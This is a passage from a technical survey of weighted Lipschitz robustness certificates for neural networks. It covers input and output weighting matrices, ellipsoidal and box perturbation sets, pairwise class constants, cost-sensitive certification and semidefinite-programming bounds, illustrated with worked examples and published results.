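for inputs between −50 and 50. They compared the true partial constants with upper bounds for two networks. One had ordinary training, and the other had spectral normalisation, which caps the spectral norm of every layer.

| Inputs allowed to move | True function | Ordinary training | Spectral normalisation |
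|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 133.9 | 6.75 |
| x₂ | 100 | 211.7 | 76.3 |
| x₃ | 100 | 299.7 | 136.0 |
| All | 141.4 | 315.3 | 141.2 |

Both networks fit the test data closely, with normalised squared errors of 0.007 and 0.011. Ordinary training left the network potentially very sensitive to x₁, an input that barely matters. Spectral normalisation brought the global constant almost exactly to its target but allowed too much sensitivity to x₁ and x₃ and too little to x₂. A scalar constraint can't correct this, because it controls only the last row of the table.

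Gupta and colleagues then applied the method to three public tabular datasets and to an air-traffic application from the company Thales. The Thales network predicts how long a flight will take from 14 variables, including distance, departure delay and the coordinates of both airports. It has ten hidden layers of 30 neurons and was trained on 2.2 million flights. The next table gives bounds on the global constants and includes adversarial training as a third method.

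| Dataset | Ordinary training | Spectral normalisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Car fuel consumption | 2.75 | 0.76 | 1.84 |
| Boston housing | 18.56 | 8.06 | 16.50 |
| Thales flight times | 45.46 | 16.62 | 34.26 |

The lower constants came with little loss of accuracy. With spectral normalisation, the mean error on flight times fell from 496 to 479 seconds. The clearest loss was on Boston housing, where the error in the predicted price rose from 2.45 to 2.96.

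On the flight data, the stars show that the network is most sensitive to the flight distance and the initial estimate of the flight time, followed by the longitudes of the airports. The partial constant for the initial estimate is close to the global constant, which is reasonable because the network's task is to refine that estimate. The result for fuel consumption is harder to use. The two most sensitive inputs are the car's weight and its origin, and the origin is a code for a region of the world. A region code cannot be slightly wrong, so no weight in R describes its error well. It makes more sense to certify each region separately.

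For pairs of inputs, Gupta and colleagues define a coupling score between 0 and 1 that measures how far the pair's joint constant exceeds the larger of the two single constants. The score can be high even when the inputs don't interact. For example, the function x₁ + x₂ has single constants of 1 and a joint constant of √2, which gives the maximum score.

### Perturbation sets estimated from data

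Security applications rarely have a datasheet that lists the expected perturbations. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) instead derives the perturbation set from the training data. The paper studies classifiers for malware, credit risk and spam, whose features have very different meanings and are often correlated. In a German credit dataset, for example, loan amount and duration have a correlation of 0.62, so a perturbation that changes one without the other may describe an implausible applicant.

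Their method modifies adversarial training. The usual version searches for the most damaging perturbation in a Euclidean ball by taking repeated steps that increase the network's loss and shrinking δ whenever it leaves the ball. Erdemir and colleagues replace the ball with the set ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, which is the ellipsoid δᵀRδ ≤ ε² with R = ΩᵀΩ. They test several sources for the matrix:

- the inverse covariance of the training data, computed either from all examples or only from the benign class that the attacker wants to imitate;
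- diagonal weights proportional to 1/ρᵢ², where ρᵢ is the correlation between feature i and the label;
- diagonal weights proportional to 1/sᵢ², where sᵢ is the feature's Shapley value, a measure of its contribution to the classifier's output;
- a mask that allows changes only to features that a known attack can alter.

The second and third options give the most informative features the smallest weights, so training limits the classifier's response to those features the most. This assumes that an attacker will change the features that influence the classifier most. The mask corresponds to infinite weights on the forbidden features.

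To compare the methods fairly, Erdemir and colleagues chose ε for each so that the average Euclidean length of the training perturbations was about the same. On Windows malware, with 2,381 features per file, they tested the networks against attacks that add bytes to the actual files without breaking them. All the ellipsoids did better than the ball at every budget. The covariance of the benign class came closest to the mask at all budgets but one, although it uses no knowledge of the attack.

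EvadeML attacks detectors of malicious PDF files by adding, removing and swapping parts of a document. An ordinarily trained network detected 11.1% of the modified files, one trained with the Euclidean ball detected 87.4%, and one trained with an ellipsoid based on the benign covariance detected 92.9%. Accuracy on unmodified files was almost the same for the last two, at 97.6% and 97.8%. Ellipsoids also outperformed the Euclidean ball at every perturbation budget on credit risk and spam, although the credit test used only 155 adversarial examples.

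To compute certificates, Erdemir and colleagues adapted an existing method based on linear programming, which uses the largest value of vᵀδ over the perturbation set for certain vectors v. Switching from a ball to an ellipsoid only requires changing this value from ε‖v‖ to ε√(vᵀR⁻¹v).

On the same network with ε = 0.3, the adapted method certified 80.2% of 1,000 spam accounts for the covariance ellipsoid and 34.7% for the Euclidean ball. The two certificates cover different sets, and a smaller set is easier to certify, so this comparison doesn't support Erdemir and colleagues' conclusion that the non-uniform bound is tighter.

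A more basic problem with using the data covariance is that it describes how examples differ from one another, while R should describe how a single example can change. The directions in which the data vary most may also be the ones that separate the classes, and a small weight in those directions pushes the network to ignore the differences it must use to classify. Using the covariance of one class reduces this conflict because it leaves out the difference between the class averages. Basing R on sensor noise avoids the conflict if the noise is small compared with the differences that the network must detect.

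### Boxes

A tolerance of ±2 K and ±500 Pa usually means that both readings can be off by the full amount at once. The possible errors then fill a rectangle, and the ellipse from the sensor example does not cover the rectangle's corners. At the corner (2 K, 500 Pa), each input contributes 1 to δᵀRδ, for a total of 2. With n inputs the total is n, so the ellipsoid must grow by a factor of √n to cover the box.

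No other ellipsoid that is centred on the box and contains it has a smaller volume. Suppose the inputs are rescaled so that every half-width is 1, and the ellipsoid δᵀMδ ≤ 1 contains all 2ⁿ corners. The average of δᵀMδ over the corners equals the trace of M, because the off-diagonal terms cancel, so the trace is at most 1. The volume is proportional to 1/√det(M), and by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, det(M) is at most 1/nⁿ, with equality only when M = I/n, which gives the ball of radius √n.

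For the two sensors, the smallest ellipse containing the box has half-widths of 2.83 K and 707 Pa. With ten inputs, the smallest ellipsoid has about 250 times the volume of the box. For a 28 × 28 image, each of its half-widths is 28 times that of the box.

The loss in the certificate can be much smaller than these figures suggest, since the smallest ellipsoid does not always give the tightest bound. Any diagonal R with positive entries that add up to 1 defines an ellipsoid that contains the rescaled box when ε = 1. Take a linear function whose output changes by 4 for a full temperature error and by 1 for a full pressure error. Its largest change over the box is 5. The smallest ellipse has weights (0.5, 0.5) and gives a bound of √(4²/0.5 + 1²/0.5) ≈ 5.83. The weights (0.8, 0.2) give √(4²/0.8 + 1²/0.2) = 5, which is exact.

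For any linear function with one output, weights proportional to the size of each input's effect give the exact value over the box. A nonlinear network has different slopes at different inputs, so one set of weights may not suit them all, but semidefinite programming can search for a good compromise.

Some methods certify boxes directly. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bound against Adversarial Attacks*, look for the largest box around an input, with a separate half-width for each feature, in which the prediction provably stays the same. Li, Ji and colleagues, in *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, also let the box extend further on one side of the input than on the other. Suppose a classifier on [0, 1] switches class at 0.5 and the input is 0.3. The largest symmetric interval around the input is [0.1, 0.5], but an asymmetric one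 can be [0, 0.5].

On one network for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small images of clothing, the sides of the asymmetric boxes were on average 1.33 times as long as those of the symmetric boxes of Liu, Tomioka and Cevher. Because each image has 784 pixels, this modest gain multiplies the volume by about 10⁹⁷, so volume is a poor guide to practical benefit in high dimensions.

No choice of R can express this asymmetry, because δ and −δ always have the same weighted length. But a global weighted bound holds for every pair of inputs, so the user can instead evaluate the network at the centre of the asymmetric box and certify an ellipsoid around that point. If the ellipsoid contains the whole box, it also contains the original input, which therefore has the same prediction as the centre.

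The boxes in these two papers are also long in the directions to which the network is insensitive, whether or not perturbations occur there. A user who starts from tolerances instead fixes the shape first, then checks whether the network is robust over that region.

### Weighted 1-norms and ∞-norms

Another way to avoid the factor √n is to give up ellipsoids. A weighted ∞-norm, max |δᵢ|/hᵢ, has a box with half-widths hᵢ as its unit ball. A weighted 1-norm, Σ wᵢ|δᵢ|, has a diamond-shaped unit ball and suits an attacker with a fixed total budget. A weighted 1-norm bound on a single output,

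|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L Σ wᵢ|aᵢ − bᵢ|,

also limits the slope of f in each input i to Lwᵢ. It therefore covers boxes as well, because the output can change by at most L Σ wᵢhᵢ over a box with half-widths hᵢ.

*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) uses weighted 1-norms throughout a network to prove that, with at least a given probability, a neural controller reaches a goal without entering unsafe states. The proof checks conditions on a grid of states and uses Lipschitz constants to extend them to the states in between, so smaller constants allow a coarser grid.

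The algorithm by Badings and colleagues assigns each layer its own weights, working backwards from the output, where all weights are 1. For every input j of a layer, it computes a score by multiplying each |Aᵢⱼ| by the weight of output i and adding up the results. The largest score becomes the layer's Lipschitz constant, and the scores divided by it become the weights for the layer before. Badings and colleagues prove that no other choice of weights gives a smaller product of layer constants for the same output weights.

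Their example network has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output. Its first weight matrix has rows (4, −1) and (−1, 1), and its second is (1, 2).

1. The second layer's scores are 1 and 2, so its constant is 2 and the hidden neurons get weights ½ and 1.
2. The first layer's scores are ½·4 + 1·1 = 3 and ½·1 + 1·1 = 1.5, so its constant is 3 and the inputs get weights 1 and ½.
3. The product is 2·3 = 6, which means |Δf| ≤ 6|Δx₁| + 3|Δx₂|.

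Without weights, the two layers have constants of 2 and 5, with a product of 10. The weights improve on this by taking into account that the first neuron, which reacts strongly to x₁, has only half as much influence on the output as the second.

Replacing every entry of the two matrices with its absolute value and then multiplying the matrices gives the coefficients 6 and 3. The same product also works for weighted ∞-norms, but the calculation runs from the inputs to the output. If the inputs can change by up to h₁ and h₂, the hidden neurons can change by up to 4h₁ + h₂ and h₁ + h₂, and the output by up to 6h₁ + 3h₂.

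Taking absolute values discards cancellation between positive and negative terms. Badings and colleagues recover some of it by writing ReLU(x) as ½x + ½|x|. The linear half allows neighbouring weight matrices to be multiplied before taking absolute values. Here that product is (2, 1), which gives a constant of 2 with the same input weights. Averaging this with the earlier constant of 6 gives 4, so the new bound is |Δf| ≤ 4|Δx₁| + 2|Δx₂|. Checking the on/off patterns of the two neurons shows that 4 and 2 are the largest slopes that occur in x₁ and x₂, so neither coefficient can be smaller.

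The method is also fast, taking 0.2 seconds on controllers and certificate networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. LipBaB, a branch-and-bound solver that can eventually find the exact constant, returned its first bound after 0.5 seconds. That bound was on average 40% larger than the weighted one, and LipBaB usually needed more than 100 seconds to improve on the weighted bound. In one task, balancing a pendulum with a success probability of at least 80%, the tighter constants alone cut the average time to find a proof from 721 to 108 seconds.

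The main drawback is that these norms can't represent correlated inputs. The off-diagonal entries of R capture whether two thermometers tend to err in the same direction, but these norms have only one weight per input. An ellipsoid therefore describes correlated noise more faithfully, although a box is better for independent tolerances.

### Attackers outside the expected set

The main objection to choosing R from expected perturbations is that an attacker can choose unexpected ones. The weighted condition permits the strongest response in the directions with the largest weights, which are the ones the user considered unlikely, so an attacker who knows R can tell which directions to try. With the R for the two thermometers, the network may respond three times as strongly per kelvin along (1, −1) as along (1, 1), and someone who can tamper with one sensor will not preserve the correlation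 of 0.8. The 95% coverage doesn't apply here either, since the attacker doesn't draw perturbations from the noise distribution.

The usual reply is that using a Euclidean ball also requires an assumption, namely that a change of one unit is equally feasible in every input. That is unreasonable for the temperature and pressure sensors. For malware, much of the ball consists of feature combinations that no working program has.

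Erdemir and colleagues provide some evidence that fitting the expected set of perturbations need not make a network less robust to other perturbations. They attacked their spam classifiers with standard methods that ignore the covariance. The table shows the share of attacks each network resisted when the training perturbations had an average length of about 1.

| Attack | Trained with Euclidean ball | Trained with benign covariance |
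|---|---|---|
| FGSM, size 0.5 | 40.2% | 81.3% |
| FGSM, size 1 | 33.0% | 79.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 52.8% | 61.9% |
| JSMA | 52.9% | 72.9% |
| DeepFool | 53.2% | 88.8% |

Certification results were also better for the network trained with the covariance. For the Euclidean ball of radius 0.3, the linear programming method certified 43.0% of spam accounts on that network, against 34.7% on the one trained with the ball. These results all come from one dataset, and the theory does not guarantee similar results on other data. Three of the attacks also ran with a toolbox's default settings, so stronger attacks could narrow the gap.

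Limiting the largest eigenvalue λ of R keeps some protection in every direction, even if the expected perturbations are wrong. The ellipsoid δᵀRδ ≤ ε² contains a Euclidean ball of radius ε/√λ, so reporting this radius along with the ellipsoid shows how large a perturbation is covered regardless of its direction. For the thermometers, the radius is 1.09 K. Using R = (Σ + τI)⁻¹ raises it to at least ε√τ. With τ = 1 and the same ε of 2.45, the ellipse's half-lengths grow from 3.28 and 1.09 to 4.10 and 2.68, so it covers both the original ellipse and the circle of radius 2.45. The network then has to respond less to perturbations in every direction.

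Against a deliberate attacker, R should reflect which features the attacker can change and how easily. This can't be inferred from how often the features vary naturally. For the malware mask, Erdemir and colleagues knew that byte-padding attacks affect only three groups of features, so they allowed perturbations only in those groups. Such a mask is only as reliable as the knowledge used to build it, since a new kind of attack could alter features that the mask holds fixed.

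## Choosing the output matrix from unequal sensitivities

Q describes how much each change in the output matters. Increasing a weight in Q tightens the condition, while increasing a weight in R loosens it.

One inequality covers most uses of Q. Suppose the user cares about a particular combination of outputs, aᵀf, for some vector a. With Q = LᵀL, the change in this combination is

aᵀΔy = (L⁻ᵀa)ᵀ(LΔy),

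where L⁻ᵀ is the transpose of L⁻¹. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its size is at most ‖L⁻ᵀa‖ · ‖LΔy‖, so for a (Q, R)-Lipschitz network and a perturbation δ

|aᵀΔy| ≤ √(aᵀQ⁻¹a) · ‖Δy‖_Q ≤ √(aᵀQ⁻¹a) · ‖δ‖_R.

Taking a = e_i, the i-th unit vector, bounds a single output. Taking a = e_i − e_j bounds the difference between two outputs, which is the bound needed to certify a classifier.

### Outputs with different units or tolerances

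In regression, each output usually has a unit and a tolerance. Suppose a network in a car sets the steering angle, which may be off by 0.5 degrees, and the cabin temperature, which may be off by 2 K. The natural choice is a diagonal Q with entries 1/0.5² = 4 and 1/2² = 0.25. If the perturbations satisfy ‖δ‖_R ≤ 1, the output changes satisfy 4Δy₁² + 0.25Δy₂² ≤ 1, which keeps both within tolerance.

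An ellipse for input tolerances has to contain the box of possible errors, but an ellipse for output tolerances has to fit inside the box of acceptable errors. The output ellipse therefore excludes the corners of the box, where both outputs drift by their full tolerance. A network that reaches a corner meets its specification but violates the condition by a factor of √2 for two outputs, or √k for k outputs. If the tolerances are independent, it is better to certify each output separately with its own R.

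Training on standardised targets already amounts to choosing a diagonal Q with entries 1/σᵢ², where σᵢ is the standard deviation of target i. These weights have the same drawback as the weights obtained by standardising inputs.

Off-diagonal entries are useful when a combination of outputs matters more than the outputs themselves. In a vehicle with one motor on each side, the difference between the two torques turns the vehicle and the sum accelerates it. If the difference may change by 1 and the sum by 10, the matrix Q with rows (1.01, −0.99) and (−0.99, 1.01) gives

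‖Δy‖²_Q = (Δy₁ − Δy₂)² + (Δy₁ + Δy₂)²/100,

which limits both quantities as required.

### The weighted margin certificate

A classifier's scores have no units, and only the differences between them affect the prediction. Let i be the predicted class and j a rival. Setting a = e_i − e_j in the general inequality shows that class i cannot lose to class j while

f_i(x) − f_j(x) > c_ij · ‖δ‖_R, where c_ij = √((e_i − e_j)ᵀQ⁻¹(e_i − e_j)).

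The prediction is safe as long as this condition holds for every rival, so the certified region is the ellipsoid in which ‖δ‖_R is less than the smallest value of (f_i − f_j)/c_ij. For a diagonal Q with entries q_i, the factor is c_ij = √(1/q_i + 1/q_j), which equals the usual √2 when Q = I.

With three classes and Q = diag(4, 1, 1), c₁₂ = c₁₃ = √(1/4 + 1) ≈ 1.12, while c₂₃ is still √2 ≈ 1.41. If the scores are 5, 2 and 1, class 1 leads class 2 by 3 and class 3 by 4, so the prediction is safe for ‖δ‖_R < 3/1.12 ≈ 2.68. With Q = I, the limit would be 3/√2 ≈ 2.12.

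The two limits use different matrices R, so this change is not necessarily an improvement. Multiplying all of Q by 4 halves every factor c_ij but also requires an R four times as large, which cancels the gain. The effects need not cancel if only one weight is raised. Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs and three scores, with gradients (0.5, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The tightest R is WᵀQW, which is diag(0.25, 2) for Q = I and diag(1, 2) for Q = diag(4, 1, 1). The table shows how far the certified region extends along each input axis, for the input above and for one where class 2 leads both rivals by 3.

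| Output matrix | Class 1 predicted: x₁, x₂ | Class 2 predicted: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Q = I | 4.24, 1.50 | 4.24, 1.50 |
| Q = diag(4, 1, 1) | 2.68, 1.90 | 2.12, 1.50 |
| Actual distance to a change of class | 6, 3 | 6, 1.5 |

For class 1, the larger weight extends the region along x₂ and shortens it along x₁. For class 2, it halves the reach along x₁ without extending the region in any other direction.

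A user who has certified a network for Q = I and some R can't change Q to diag(4, 1, 1) and keep the same R. Without a new computation, the only safe replacement for R is 4R, which certifies a smaller region than the original certificate.

Q has two roles in classification. For a trained network, the scores are fixed and Q is only a tool in the proof, so the best Q is the one that certifies the most, regardless of which classes matter. For a network still to be built, Q and R are requirements, so raising q₁ forces the score of class 1 to respond less to the input, which makes large leads harder to achieve. Pauli and colleagues have this second role in mind when they suggest weighting classes by importance.

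### Weights on pairs of classes

A diagonal Q puts its weights on classes, although mistakes involve pairs of them. A simple way to weight the pairs is to choose a number w_ij ≥ 0 for each and set

Q = Σ w_ij (e_i − e_j)(e_i − e_j)ᵀ,

with the sum over all pairs. Then ‖Δy‖²_Q is the sum of w_ij(Δy_i − Δy_j)², so each score difference has its own weight. This Q ignores any change that raises all scores equally. It is therefore only semidefinite, but adding a small multiple of the all-ones matrix makes it definite without altering any c_ij.

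Even equal weights can improve on Q = I. With k classes and every w_ij = 1/k, all the factors are still √2, and any R that works for Q = I also works here, but often a smaller R does too. In the linear example, the first entry of R falls from 0.25 to 0.17, which extends the reach along x₁ from 4.24 to 5.20 and leaves the reach along x₂ unchanged.

For three classes with w₁₂ = 4 and w₁₃ = w₂₃ = 1, the factors are c₁₂ ≈ 0.47 and c₁₃ = c₂₃ ≈ 0.75. A given lead between classes 1 and 2 therefore certifies a perturbation about 1.6 times as large as the same lead between either of them and class 3.

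The factors aren't independent. They always satisfy c_ik ≤ c_ij + c_jk, because f_i − f_k is the sum of f_i − f_j and f_j − f_k. If the scores for "pedestrian" and "shadow" must move together, and so must those for "shadow" and "road", then the scores for "pedestrian" and "road" cannot move far apart.

The limiting case puts all the weight on one pair of classes, giving Q = (e_i − e_j)(e_i − e_j)ᵀ. Then ‖Δy‖_Q is |Δy_i − Δy_j|, the factor c_ij equals 1, and the condition bounds that score difference directly. In the linear example with classes 1 and 2, the safe region becomes the strip |0.5δ₁ − δ₂| < 3. One edge of the strip is exactly where class 2 overtakes class 1. But this Q gives no bound for any other pair, so a complete certificate needs a separate R for each rival class.

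### One constant per pair of classes

If the matrix for each pair is a multiple of the identity, R = L_ij²I, the limiting case reduces to a pairwise Lipschitz constant L_ij, which is the Lipschitz constant of f_i − f_j. Certified training methods have used such constants for several years, without the matrix notation.

In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) start with a Lipschitz constant L_i for each class score f_i. They add an output to the network whose score is the largest value of f_j + (L_i + L_j)ε over all rivals j of the predicted class i. The network abstains when this output is the highest, because some rival might then overtake class i within distance ε of the input. Training treats the extra output as a class that is never correct, so an ordinary loss function penalises every input that the network cannot certify. An earlier method, Lipschitz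 Margin Training, adds √2·ρ·ε to the score of every class except the true one, which also penalises rivals whose decision boundaries are far away.

The sum L_i + L_j covers the worst case, in which one score falls as fast as possible while the other rises as fast as possible. A diagonal Q with weights proportional to 1/L_i and 1/L_j achieves this bound, and no diagonal Q can do better when only the constants L_i and L_j are known. In an appendix, Leino and colleagues replace the sum with a direct bound on how fast the difference between the two scores can change, which can be much smaller if the scores tend to move together.

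In *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) measured how much the direct bound helps. They computed upper bounds on all three quantities for networks they had trained and averaged the bounds over all pairs of classes.

| Dataset | Pairwise L_ij | L_i + L_j | √2·ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 64.10 | 212.68 | 419.83 |
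| CIFAR-10 | 11.26 | 18.30 | 23.43 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 9.46 | 14.77 | 60.37 |

For a typical lead on CIFAR-10, the pairwise constant certifies about twice the radius that √2·ρ does. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the ratio is about 6.5. Both constants are upper bounds, so part of the gap may come from looser estimates of ρ.

The bounds use the same trick as Badings and colleagues' weighted 1-norms, splitting each activation into a linear half and a remainder. For a network x ↦ W₂φ(W₁x) with a slope-restricted activation φ, let v = (e_i − e_j)ᵀW₂, the difference between two rows of W₂. Then

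L_ij ≤ ½‖vW₁‖ + ½‖v‖·‖W₁‖.

Anything the two scores have in common cancels in v before the calculation takes any norms.

Fazlyab and colleagues also train with these constants, using a loss term that increases the smallest value of (f_i − f_j)/L_ij. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, this gives 64.2% certified accuracy, compared with 58.4% for Leino and colleagues. On MNIST at radius 1.58, they report 63.4% against 50.1%, but Leino and colleagues had reported 62.8% with a different activation function. On Tiny-ImageNet, the new method does worse, with 18.0% against 22.4%.

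The main drawback is the number of pairs. Ten classes form 45 pairs, the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet form 19,900, and 1,000 classes form 499,500. Fazlyab and colleagues list this as a limitation for training, where the constants change at every step. After training, the constants need to be computed only once, and each certificate uses only the pairs that involve the predicted class.

A faster method computes one bound for everything before the last layer and multiplies it by ‖w_i − w_j‖, where w_i is row i of the last weight matrix. Each additional pair then requires computing only one vector norm, but the bound captures cancellation only in the last layer. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, use this formula in a program with a computer-checked proof of correctness. The program calculates with exact fractions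 to avoid rounding errors. The flawed certifier they had examined was Leino and colleagues' implementation. Among other errors, it certified, at any radius, every output whose scores were all equal, even though the lead is then zero.

A single weighted bound is a compromise between √2·ρ and separate pairwise constants. A single choice of the matrices Q and R gives a bound for every pair of classes, and Q can make some of these bounds tighter than others.

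### Last-layer normalisation

The last layer also matters in networks built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Such a network typically has the form f(x) = Wg(x) + b, where g is 1-Lipschitz and W has orthonormal rows. The difference between any two rows then has length √2, which gives the usual certificate.

Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, argue that orthogonality makes learning harder when there are many classes. Turning one row towards a better direction forces the other rows to turn too, which can undo what the network has learned about other classes. They drop the constraint and certify the prediction within a radius of

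min over j of (f_i − f_j)/‖w_i − w_j‖.

With no constraint on the output matrix, its rows often grew long and the certificates shrank. Last-layer normalisation therefore divides each row by its length but lets its direction vary. For two unit rows at an angle θ, ‖w_i − w_j‖ = √(2 − 2cos θ). This equals 1 at 60 degrees, √2 at 90 degrees and 2 when the rows are opposite, so similar classes can have a smaller factor.

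On CIFAR-100 with a 15-layer network, normalisation alone raised ordinary accuracy from 42.9% to 47.7% and certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 28.8% to 33.5%. With 40 layers, the gains were only 1.1 and 1.7 percentage points. Singla and colleagues found no significant gain on CIFAR-10, where each row has only nine others to stay orthogonal to.

Pauli and colleagues interpret this normalisation as a diagonal output matrix Q. Dividing row i by its length divides changes in score i by that length. The Euclidean length of the normalised change therefore equals ‖Δy‖_Q, where Δy is the change in the original scores and Q has diagonal entries q_i = 1/‖w_i‖².

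The interpretation explains the scaling but not the whole method. Normalising the rows changes the scores and can change the predicted class, whereas changing Q affects only how the output is measured. The certificate also depends on the angles between rows, which a diagonal Q doesn't capture. If the rows aren't orthogonal, R = I may not be valid for this Q. With k nearly parallel rows, R must be almost k times as large. The weights depend only on the row lengths that training produces, so they don't express importance.

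### Misclassification costs

Work on cost-sensitive robustness starts from a cost matrix C, where C_ij is the harm done when an attacker changes an input of class i so that the network assigns it to class j. Such matrices are rarely symmetric. For example, mistaking a malignant tumour for a benign one is much worse than the reverse.

Q cannot express this asymmetry because c_ij always equals c_ji. The remedy is to move the decision threshold by subtracting a constant from the benign score. Q and R remain valid because the constant cancels in the difference between the outputs at two inputs. The shift increases the lead of every malignant prediction and reduces the lead of every benign one, but also causes more false alarms.

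Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, put the costs in the training loss instead. Their certificates cover perturbations that change each pixel by at most ε. For each input and each rival class j, a method based on linear programming computes a lower bound J_j on the lead over j within this box. The loss is the ordinary classification loss plus a multiple of

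log(1 + Σ C_ij · exp(−J_j)),

averaged over the inputs of each class i that has costly mistakes. A costly rival with a small or negative J_j adds a large penalty, and a rival with zero cost adds nothing. The output norm plays no part here. Each J_j concerns one score difference, as in the limiting case of Q, and the costs determine only which differences matter in training and evaluation.

The table shows the share of relevant test inputs without a certificate against the costly mistakes. The baseline is the same kind of network trained for robustness against all mistakes equally. ε is 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

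| Costly mistakes | Baseline | Cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 4 becomes 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| MNIST: 8 becomes any other digit | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| MNIST: any odd digit becomes any other digit | 14.45% | 9.97% |
| CIFAR-10: frog becomes bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10: dog becomes any other class | 57.20% | 28.90% |

The gains are generally largest when few mistakes are costly. Ordinary accuracy changed little on MNIST and improved on CIFAR-10, where the error rate fell from 31.8% to 27.9% in the frog example. Some of that improvement may be unrelated to costs, because the new loss has a separate term for ordinary accuracy and the baseline loss does not.

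Zhang and Evans also tested graded costs. To model a forger who wants to increase the amount on a cheque, they made the cost of changing a digit to a larger one equal to the square of the difference. The average certified cost per input fell from 2.245 to 0.947.

Linear programming limits this method to small networks. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, scale it up with randomised smoothing. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, and the network assigns a share p_i of the noisy copies to the winning class and p_j to a rival. The rival cannot overtake the winner within a radius of

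(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_i) − Φ⁻¹(p_j)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The usual certificate takes the strongest rival of all, and the cost-sensitive one takes the strongest rival among the costly classes. For example, let σ = 0.5, and suppose 70% of the copies go to the winner, 25% to a harmless class and at most 2% to any costly class. The usual radius is 0.30 and the cost-sensitive radius is 0.64. Between the two, the prediction may change, but only to a harmless class.

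In practice the shares are estimates from a finite sample. The algorithm computes both radii, each valid with probability at least 1 − α, and reports the larger. By a union bound, the reported radius is valid with probability at least 1 − 1.5α.

Xin and colleagues also use C as a set of weights in the training loss, which rewards larger radii against costly classes. Like Zhang and Evans, they don't change the output norm. On CIFAR-10, when only one type of mistake was costly, their network certified 92.4% of the relevant inputs at radius 0.5. The best method that ignored costs certified 58.0%, and a simpler method that only gave extra weight to the sensitive examples certified 80.4%. When every mistake on one class was costly, their network's lead over the simpler method was much smaller, at 54.8% against 53.5%. In that case the cost-sensitive radius is the same as the usual one, so any gain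 has to come from training.

They compared their method with Zhang and Evans's on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, again treating one kind of misclassification as costly. The certified shares were close, at 93.5% for their method and 92.4% for Zhang and Evans's, but their method's overall accuracy was 80.9%, against 61.2%. Of the two methods, only Zhang and Evans's gives deterministic guarantees.

The most realistic test used HAM10k, a dataset of skin lesion images, and weighted a missed malignant lesion ten times as heavily as a false alarm. The new method certified 34.4% of the cost-sensitive cases, compared with 21.1% for the best method that weighted all errors equally. It had the highest recall of the smoothed classifiers, but that was only 41.3%, so it missed more than half of the malignant lesions even without an attack.

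## Certifying a trained network by semidefinite programming

After training, the weights are fixed, and the task is to prove the weighted condition for given Q and R or to find the best R for which a proof exists. Checking every on/off pattern is feasible only for small networks. Semidefinite programming avoids this enumeration by using only one fact about each neuron, the slope inequality Δy(Δu − Δy) ≥ 0. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues introduced this method for the scalar constant, under the name LipSDP, in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

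### One hidden layer

A network with one hidden layer computes f(x) = W₁φ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁, where φ applies a slope-restricted activation to each neuron. If two inputs differ by Δx, the inputs to the hidden neurons differ by W₀Δx, because the bias cancels. The neurons' outputs then differ by some Δh, and the network's outputs differ by W₁Δh.

1. The slope inequality for neuron i is Δhᵢ((W₀Δx)ᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≥ 0. Multiply it by 2λᵢ for some number λᵢ ≥ 0 and add up the results. With the λᵢ on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, the sum is 2ΔhᵀΛ(W₀Δx − Δh) ≥ 0.
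2. The weighted condition requires ΔxᵀRΔx − ΔhᵀW₁ᵀQW₁Δh ≥ 0. This holds if the left-hand side is at least as large as the sum from step 1, which is never negative.
3. Subtracting that sum leaves a quadratic expression in Δx and Δh. It is nonnegative for all vectors Δx and Δh exactly when

[R, −W₀ᵀΛ; −ΛW₀, 2Λ − W₁ᵀQW₁] ⪰ 0,

where the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks.

The weights and Q are known, so the matrix is linear in the unknowns R and Λ, and the condition is an LMI. Setting Q = I and R = ρ²I and minimising ρ² gives LipSDP. Fazlyab and colleagues say that their framework extends to weighted norms, but they work out only the Euclidean case.

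For a single neuron, f(x) = w₁φ(w₀x), the LMI reduces to r(2λ − qw₁²) ≥ λ²w₀². The smallest r that satisfies it is qw₀²w₁², attained at λ = qw₁². This bound is exact when the slope of φ reaches 1.

The same derivation works for any activation function whose slope stays between two numbers α and β, such as GELU, whose slope ranges from about −0.13 to 1.13. The starting inequality is then (Δy − αΔu)(βΔu − Δy) ≥ 0.

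### Why Λ must be diagonal

The original LipSDP allowed more general multipliers. Since all neurons use the same activation function, Fazlyab and colleagues also applied the slope inequality to pairs of neurons, which adds off-diagonal entries to Λ. Pauli and colleagues note that a 2021 paper showed this is incorrect.

The mistake is easy to see with two ReLU neurons. Suppose the input to the first rises from 0 to 1 and the input to the second rises from −3 to −1. The inputs change by 1 and 2, and the outputs by 1 and 0. The pairwise version would require

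(Δh₁ − Δh₂)((Δu₁ − Δu₂) − (Δh₁ − Δh₂)) ≥ 0,

but the left-hand side is 1·(−1 − 1) = −2. The slope inequality compares two values of one function. Here it would have to compare two changes that start from different points.

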